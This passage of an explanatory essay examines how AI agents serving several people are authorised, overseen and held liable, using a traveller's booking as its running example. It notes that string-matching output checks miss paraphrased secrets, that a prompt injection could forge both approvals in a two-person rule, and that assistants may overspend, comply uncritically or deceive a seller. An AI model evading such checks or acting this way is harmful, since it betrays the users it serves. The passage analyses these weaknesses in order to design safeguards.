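4. A final check replaces any reply that contains a forbidden item with a refusal.

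On the access-control test, a DeepSeek model's score for withholding information rose from 92.6 to 100, and its score for serving authorized users rose from 59.7 to 98.9. None of the four models tested leaked anything by the study's measure. But both the final check and the measure look for listed pieces of text. If the salary file contains "€64,000", a reply containing "a little under sixty-five thousand" could pass the check and count as safe. The audience rule avoids this weakness in a shared channel because the model never receives the figure.

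### Actions that need several people's approval

Suppose the trip costs €3,000 and the money comes from a project budget that five people control. They could set the number of approvals required, called the threshold, at all five, a majority or some other fixed number. If *k* of *n* people must approve, any *k* of them can together authorize a payment, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it by refusing or failing to answer.

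| Rule for five people | Approvals needed | People whose refusal or absence blocks the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 5 | 1 |
| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold of two | 2 | 4 |

A high approval threshold protects against a stolen account or a careless approval, but one person on holiday can stop the trip. A low threshold keeps work moving, but it lets a few people spend money over the others' objections. It also gives each person fewer requests to answer, which matters if people approve prompts without reading them.

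The right rule for approving an agent's action depends on whose interests are at stake. A majority can reasonably decide how to spend a shared budget, but it shouldn't be able to open one member's private calendar without that member's consent.

The approvals also have to be for the same action. If Mara approves a €420 flight and Jon approves a €480 one, neither flight has two approvals. The two approvals must also come from different people. A shared assistant with authority to approve payments for both Mara and Jon could supply both approvals itself, so a single prompt injection would be enough to defeat the two-person rule.

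The group should decide in advance what happens when someone withdraws consent. Under a unanimous rule, any one person's withdrawal ends the grant. Under a threshold rule, the grant would naturally continue while enough approvals remain. If two of three people must approve and all three did, the grant continues after Jon withdraws. If only Mara and Jon approved, his withdrawal ends it. A group might also let any member suspend spending for a day, since a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken payment.

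### Delegation as a graph of relationships

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, include group approval in a broader model of delegation. They distinguish six types, which a system can combine:

| Type | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Full | All of the person's authority, without conditions |
| Scoped | Authority over only some actions or resources |
| Conditional | Authority that applies only in certain circumstances, such as on the company network |
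| Depth-bounded | Authority it can pass on only a fixed number of times |
| Temporal | Authority that starts or ends at a set time |
| Group | Authority that several people must approve |

Their model uses relationship-based access control, which works out permissions from a graph of connections between people and resources. For example, Mara may read the itinerary because she is a viewer of the folder that contains it. Ibrahim and Li add agents to such a graph without changing the rules for people. An agent may read a file only if it meets two conditions:

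- A chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may read the file.
- The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to, such as a project.

Every permission an agent receives provably meets both conditions. If Mara's delegation expires and the agent has no other valid chain, it loses access at the next check. A malicious document can influence what the agent tries to do, but it can't add a connection to the graph.

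A shared agent needs only one authorized person for each permission. Suppose Mara and Jon both delegate to the same assistant, and the files belong to the project where it has a session. The assistant may read the salary file through Mara and the client notes through Jon, so it gets the union of their rights. The check doesn't depend on which of them the session serves or who will see the answer. The proof still holds because it shows only that each permission comes from some authorized person. A shared channel needs the stronger condition that *every* viewer may read the file.

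Developers could add that condition with existing tools. The model runs on OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine, and OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* describes queries that list everything a person may see. An application could run such a query for each person in the channel and keep only the files that appear in every list.

Ibrahim and Li's model has limited support for joint approval. A trusted component checks that enough people have approved before it adds the delegation to the graph, but the model has no general way to count approvals afterwards. If Jon, one of the approvers, later withdraws, another component has to detect that too few approvals remain and remove the delegation.

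The evaluation measured speed on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest test had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, at most about a third longer than without agents. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as without agents, which means a minority of checks were much slower. The tests didn't cover group approval or agents shared by people with different rights. The design also assumes one central trust domain, so it would suit Mara's employer better than a trip involving an airline, a marketplace and a bank.

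### Separate assistants that negotiate

If Mara and Jon each have an assistant, neither assistant needs the other person's files. Mara's assistant could propose three hotels within her price limit, and Jon's could accept one or suggest others. Each assistant books with the authorization its own user gave it, so Jon's assistant can't commit Mara's money.

Negotiation still reveals information. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how assistants affect people other than their users, notes that personal agents can carry private details from email, documents and calendars into tasks that involve others. If Mara's assistant explained that she couldn't leave before noon because of a medical appointment, Jon's assistant would learn more than it needs. Limiting Mara's assistant to her free and busy times helps because it can't see the appointment's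 title.

An agreement between the two assistants should take effect only when each confirms the same terms under its own grant. Otherwise, Jon's assistant might book a non-refundable twin room before Mara's has confirmed the terms.

### Conflicts of interest and loyalty

Separate assistants may not be independent if one company runs both. Suppose only one seat is left at €420, and Mara and Jon both want it. The company's software determines whose request goes first. The conflict is more serious if the company also runs the sales agent for a hotel. Mara's assistant has information that she would pay up to €400 for a room, and the hotel's agent could use it to charge her more.

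Separate memory and credentials would stop the hotel's agent from learning her limit, but they wouldn't change the company's incentives. If the company earns a commission from the hotel, it has a reason to make her assistant recommend a €390 room there over a better €300 room elsewhere, and the bank would allow either payment.

Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, which collaborated on South's paper, proposes that agents owe a duty of loyalty to the people they serve. The idea comes from the law on lawyers, trustees and others who act for someone else. They generally must put that person's interests before their own and disclose conflicts, and they often need informed consent to represent both sides. For Mara's assistant, the duty would cover choices her envelope leaves open, such as which of two affordable rooms to book.

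One objection is that a company with millions of users can't be loyal to all of them when they compete. If Mara and Jon both want the last seat, the company's equal duties to them don't determine who gets it. The company could tell both of them about the conflict and apply a neutral rule, such as first come, first served. This would be fair, but people expect more loyalty from a lawyer who represents only them.

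Disloyalty is also hard to detect. Mara sees the room her assistant chose but usually not the ones it rejected. An auditor could compare the assistant's recommendations with the options it found and check whether hotels that pay commission appear unusually often. This could reveal bias across many bookings, but a single poor choice might just be a mistake.

Loyalty can also harm outsiders. An assistant that served only Mara's interests might lie to a hotel about a competing offer or hold several rooms until she decided. A workable duty of loyalty would therefore need limits, such as requiring the assistant to be honest with the other side and respect other people's rights.

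It may also be unclear whose interests a shared assistant should put first. Mara wants a flexible ticket, Jon wants to arrive early, and their employer, which is paying, wants the cheapest fare. The grant could state whose preferences decide each question. For example, the employer could set a price limit and each traveller could choose among the flights below it. This would leave the assistant fewer conflicts to resolve, and give Mara a rule to cite if it sacrificed her preferences for Jon's convenience.

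## Who is answerable for what an agent does under a grant?

A rule in Mara's grant means little unless a person or company is answerable when an agent breaks it. Suppose her assistant books a hotel suite for €950, payable at check-in. That exceeds her €900 limit, but the bank has no payment to refuse yet. Either Mara owes the hotel €950, or the hotel or a company that ran the software bears the loss.

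### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Agency law has long addressed who is answerable when one person acts for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, describes several ways an agent can bind a principal to a contract.

An agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants it to do so. If Mara tells a human travel agent to spend at most €900, the agent has no actual authority to book the suite.

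The agent has apparent authority if the hotel reasonably believes the agent may act for Mara and that belief traces back to something she said or did. The agent's own assurance isn't enough. If Mara had written to the hotel that her travel agent would arrange everything, without mentioning a limit, she would owe the €950. She could then try to recover the excess from the agent.

Ratification is approval of an agent's act after the fact. If Mara learns the price and stays in the suite anyway, she ratifies the booking, and it binds her as though she had authorized it. She has to know the important facts first, and she can't keep the suite while rejecting the price.

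If none of these applies, the contract doesn't bind Mara, and the hotel can usually claim its loss from the travel agent, because the travel agent implicitly promised that it had authority when it made the booking. The hotel loses this claim if it knew that the travel agent lacked authority.

### Why the law treats software as a tool

Software can't take the travel agent's place under these rules, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. The *Restatement* therefore treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly.

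The company behind the assistant, however, could owe Mara the duties of a legal agent if it agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. Those duties would include responsibility for any subagents it appointed. Much depends on its terms of service, and the company has an obvious incentive to state there that it only supplies software.

Treating software as a tool gives users a reason to choose it carefully and limit what it can do. But this seems harsh on Mara, who did both and whose assistant ignored her limit. Chopra and White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that agency law would handle such cases better, because it would bind users only to contracts within the software's actual or apparent authority.

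For the €950 suite, the two approaches would probably work out like this:

| | The hotel could not see the limit | The hotel could see the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rules applied to software | Mara owes €950 if she gave the hotel reason to rely on the assistant | Mara owes nothing unless she ratifies the booking |
| Software as a tool | The booking counts as Mara's own, so she owes €950 | The booking counts as Mara's own, but she can cancel it as a mistake |

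The bottom right cell relies on a general rule of US contract law that one side's serious mistake can make a contract voidable if the other side had reason to know of it. The approaches differ most when Mara has had no contact with the hotel. The hotel then relied only on the assistant's word, so under agency rules she might owe nothing. A signed grant that named the assistant but hid the amount would weaken her position, because the hotel could treat the grant as her own statement.

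The meaning of "could see" is less clear when the hotel's software receives the limit and ignores it. A court would probably ask whether a reasonable hotel would have set up its software to check the limit. Mara therefore has a legal reason to send her limit with every booking, even though doing so might raise the price. Her bank could instead tell the hotel only that €950 is over her limit, which would give the hotel notice without revealing the limit itself.

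### Automated contracts in the United States and the European Union

Under both US and EU law, software can make contracts without a person reviewing them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), adopted by every US state except New York, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no human knew what they did or read the terms. The official commentary describes such an agent as a tool, but says courts may have to reconsider this if software becomes able to act autonomously.

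The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind, so the question of Mara's suite depends on other law. The uniform act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software, for example if Mara typed the wrong date and the hotel's system gave her no chance to correct it. That rule doesn't cover a mistake by her own assistant.

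Courts have mostly held businesses to what their systems did. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed policy its computer had reinstated. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

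The EU's Electronic Commerce Directive (2000) requires member states to allow electronic contracts and requires sellers to let consumers correct input errors before they order. National law decides whom a contract binds. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on an automated flight booking in which a customer had entered a second passenger's name as "still unknown". The court held that the meaning of an order depends on how a human recipient would understand it, not on how the airline's system processes it. By that reasoning, a hotel couldn't dismiss a clearly stated €900 limit just because its software had no field for one.

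The UN's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) addresses Mara's problem more directly, but it has no force until a country enacts it. It generally attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system. The other side can't rely on an action the user couldn't reasonably have expected if it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. These rules lead to much the same results as the table.

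Product liability law is less useful here. The EU's new directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for the cost of an expensive room booked by an agent.

### Payment protection

If the hotel charges Mara's card, payment law may help her, but several protections don't cover charges made with apparent authority. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but a use counts as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it.

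*Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991) shows how much this definition leaves out. A company gave a pilot a fuel card for use on certain flights, and the pilot charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The fuel sellers could not see the restriction. A federal appeals court found that the pilot had apparent authority, so the company had to pay.

US rules that protect bank customers against unauthorized debits do not cover payments by a person to whom the customer gave the means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. An American user who gives an assistant her bank login could therefore lose this protection. If the law treats the assistant as a tool rather than a person, its payments may count as her own.

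Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way she agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer bears at most €50 unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A record that someone used her credentials doesn't necessarily prove that she consented. If she let a seller charge her without fixing the amount, she has eight weeks to ask for a refund of a charge that was more than she could reasonably have expected. A signed payment mandate would be useful evidence in either case. Banks can contract out of several of these rules with business customers, so Mara is better off paying from her personal account, even for a work trip.

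### When the platform objects

Mara can give her assistant only the rights she has. If a shop's terms bar software agents from its customers' accounts, her permission may not be enough. The main test of this so far is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can sign in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders.

In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In its complaint, Amazon called the access a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity argues that internet users should be free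 to choose their own AI. Perplexity also suggested that Amazon's real objection was that agents can't see advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred Perplexity's agent. She found that Amazon hadn't authorized the access, whatever permission the user had given, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned her order on 4 August.

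The appeal depended on how Comet works, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. The shopper's own browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

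The judges limited their ruling to the hacking laws and the evidence before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the blog's owner, Eric Goldman, raises the possibility that Amazon might bring claims against users if they are the ones who access the store. He sees no easy solution. If any website could bar visitors by contract, people might break the law without knowing it, but Amazon had made its wishes clear, and websites need legal protection against hostile access.

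MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity in it of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). A federal judge has since trimmed the complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). The judge has not decided whether those claims succeed.

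### Amazon and Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, manage calendars and book services, on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a message stating that unauthorized agents violate terms Amazon's customers have accepted.

Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses should operate openly and let them decide whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Meta gave no notice, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Amazon also says agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

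Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them, much like the credential brokers described earlier. Muse also asks users to confirm sensitive actions, and a second agent, Sentinel, approves whatever Muse sends online, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. These measures address security, not Amazon's claim that it should decide who may shop in its store.

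Amazon and Meta both have money at stake in whether Meta's Muse agent can shop on Amazon. UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*, which relays a November report by *Fortune*, says the companies are discussing access but have not reached an agreement. Amazon fears that Muse could lead shoppers to bypass its advertising listings, which bring in $68.6 billion a year. Meta expects a small commission on purchases, which gives it a conflict of interest when Muse recommends a product. Amazon's chief executive has said the company might admit outside agents in return for a fair exchange of value.

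So far, a user's permission has protected an agent's developer from one kind of hacking claim, in one appeals court and on one set of facts. It hasn't obliged any shop to serve the agent. The EU's payment rules go further for bank accounts. They let a licensed company start payments from a customer's online account with the customer's consent, and the bank can't require a contract with that company first. The company must identify itself to the bank. A similar rule for shops would give Amazon the identification it demands, but Amazon could no longer refuse an agent that the customer had authorized.

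### What the record should contain

A person can hold someone to account only if there is evidence of what happened. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human principal, confirm that it stayed within what she delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all of this. For the €950 suite, a useful record would contain the following:

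| Field | Possible entry | Dispute it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Mara, with proof of her sign-in | Did a stranger use her name? |
| Agent | The assistant, its version, its operator and any agents between it and the hotel | Which company has to explain the booking? |
| Grant | The signed envelope, and the part of it that the hotel received | Could the hotel see the €900 limit? |
| Policy version | The hotel's checking rules on that day | Did the hotel change its rules afterwards? |
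| Decision | Allowed at €950, with the time and the reason | Did anyone compare the price with the limit? |
| Result | Suite reserved, payment due at check-in | Did the booking go through, and on what terms? |

The assistant's company can't supply all of this, because only the hotel knows which rules it applied. Each company should therefore keep its own signed entries under a shared identifier for the errand.

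A company that faces a claim also has a reason to edit its log. Linked hashes make this easier to detect, because each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
h4 = H(h3, entry 4)
```

If the hotel changes the price in entry 2, the recomputed hash no longer matches h2. The hotel could recalculate h2 and every later hash, but anyone who had kept a copy of the original h4 would notice the difference.

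Removing the latest entries is easier. Suppose entry 4 records Mara's complaint that the suite is over her limit. If the hotel deletes entry 4 and h4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, because nothing in entry 3 depends on what came after it. An auditor who sees only the shortened log cannot tell that anything is missing.

To prevent this, the hotel could regularly send its newest hash and the number of entries to an outside party, such as Mara's bank or a public log. An auditor could then detect the removal of any entry made before the last report, but not of later ones. For important events, Mara's assistant should get a signed receipt at once and keep its own copy. Even a complete chain doesn't prove that the hotel wrote true entries or recorded everything.

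### The privacy cost of traceable agents

The record that proves who booked the suite also adds to the profile of Mara that audit trails build. Companies that make agents are well placed to collect such information. In a proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026, two users allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited after they had turned off access to their browsing history. International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* stresses that no court has ruled on these allegations.

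Selective disclosure reduces the conflict between privacy and accountability. As with the credentials described earlier, the shared log would hold only hashes, while Mara keeps the fields and their random values. In a dispute about the suite, she can reveal the price, her limit and the hotel's receipt without showing the arbitrator her travel dates or other bookings. The hotel needs its own copies of the fields relevant to its defence, or Mara could block its case by withholding them.

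Anyone who reads the log can still see when she used an agent and how often. If every company knows her by the same identifier, the companies can also combine their records. She could use a different identifier with each company, but then someone must be able to link those identifiers to her when a court needs to know who made a booking. Whoever does this would hold the most sensitive list, so it should probably not be the company that runs her assistant.

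### How responsibility gets lost along a chain

A good record may show that every agent did roughly what the previous one asked and that the result was still wrong. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain this with the "zone of indifference", a term from research on organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. Current models have a wide zone because they generally comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. In a long chain, each agent can pass on a small misunderstanding without taking responsibility for it.

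Suppose Mara asks for a quiet room near her meeting. Her assistant asks the hotel agent for "the quietest option nearby", and the hotel agent tells its helper to secure the best quiet room before it sells out. The helper books a non-refundable suite. Each request seems reasonable on its own, but nobody has compared the result with what Mara wanted.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person, but they note that models' tendency to please may make them less likely to question an instruction. These challenges and referrals could also easily become another stream of prompts for people to answer. Even an agent that handles ambiguity well can't pay compensation for harm it causes.

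Their other proposal, "liability firebreaks", bears more directly on who pays. They would make the firebreaks stricter for irreversible actions. For Mara's booking, a firebreak might require the marketplace either to accept full liability for its helpers or to ask her before making a non-refundable reservation. Agency law already does something similar when it makes an agent answerable for its subagents. A company would probably charge for taking on this risk, and would have a reason to use fewer unfamiliar helpers.

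### From liability to redress

Even if the law is on Mara's side, a dispute over €950 may not be worth pursuing. The EU has a simplified court procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, but she would have to know which company to name and where it is based. If the assistant's company blames the marketplace and the marketplace blames the hotel, she may have to start more than one case.

The Legal Context Protocol is a proposed way to get redress for transactions between agents. For a protocol like this to help Mara, each booking would have to specify the company behind every agent, the law that applies, the body that will hear a complaint and the records it will accept. Her assistant could then refuse to deal with a seller that offered no acceptable way to resolve a dispute.

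If the assistant agrees to these terms automatically, the same problem arises as with the booking, because it might accept an arbitration clause that Mara would have rejected. Her envelope should limit which dispute terms the assistant may accept. EU consumer law can also invalidate an unfair clause that keeps a consumer out of court, although Mara may not count as a consumer on a work trip. Even if she wins, she won't get her €950 back from a start-up that has no money or insurance.
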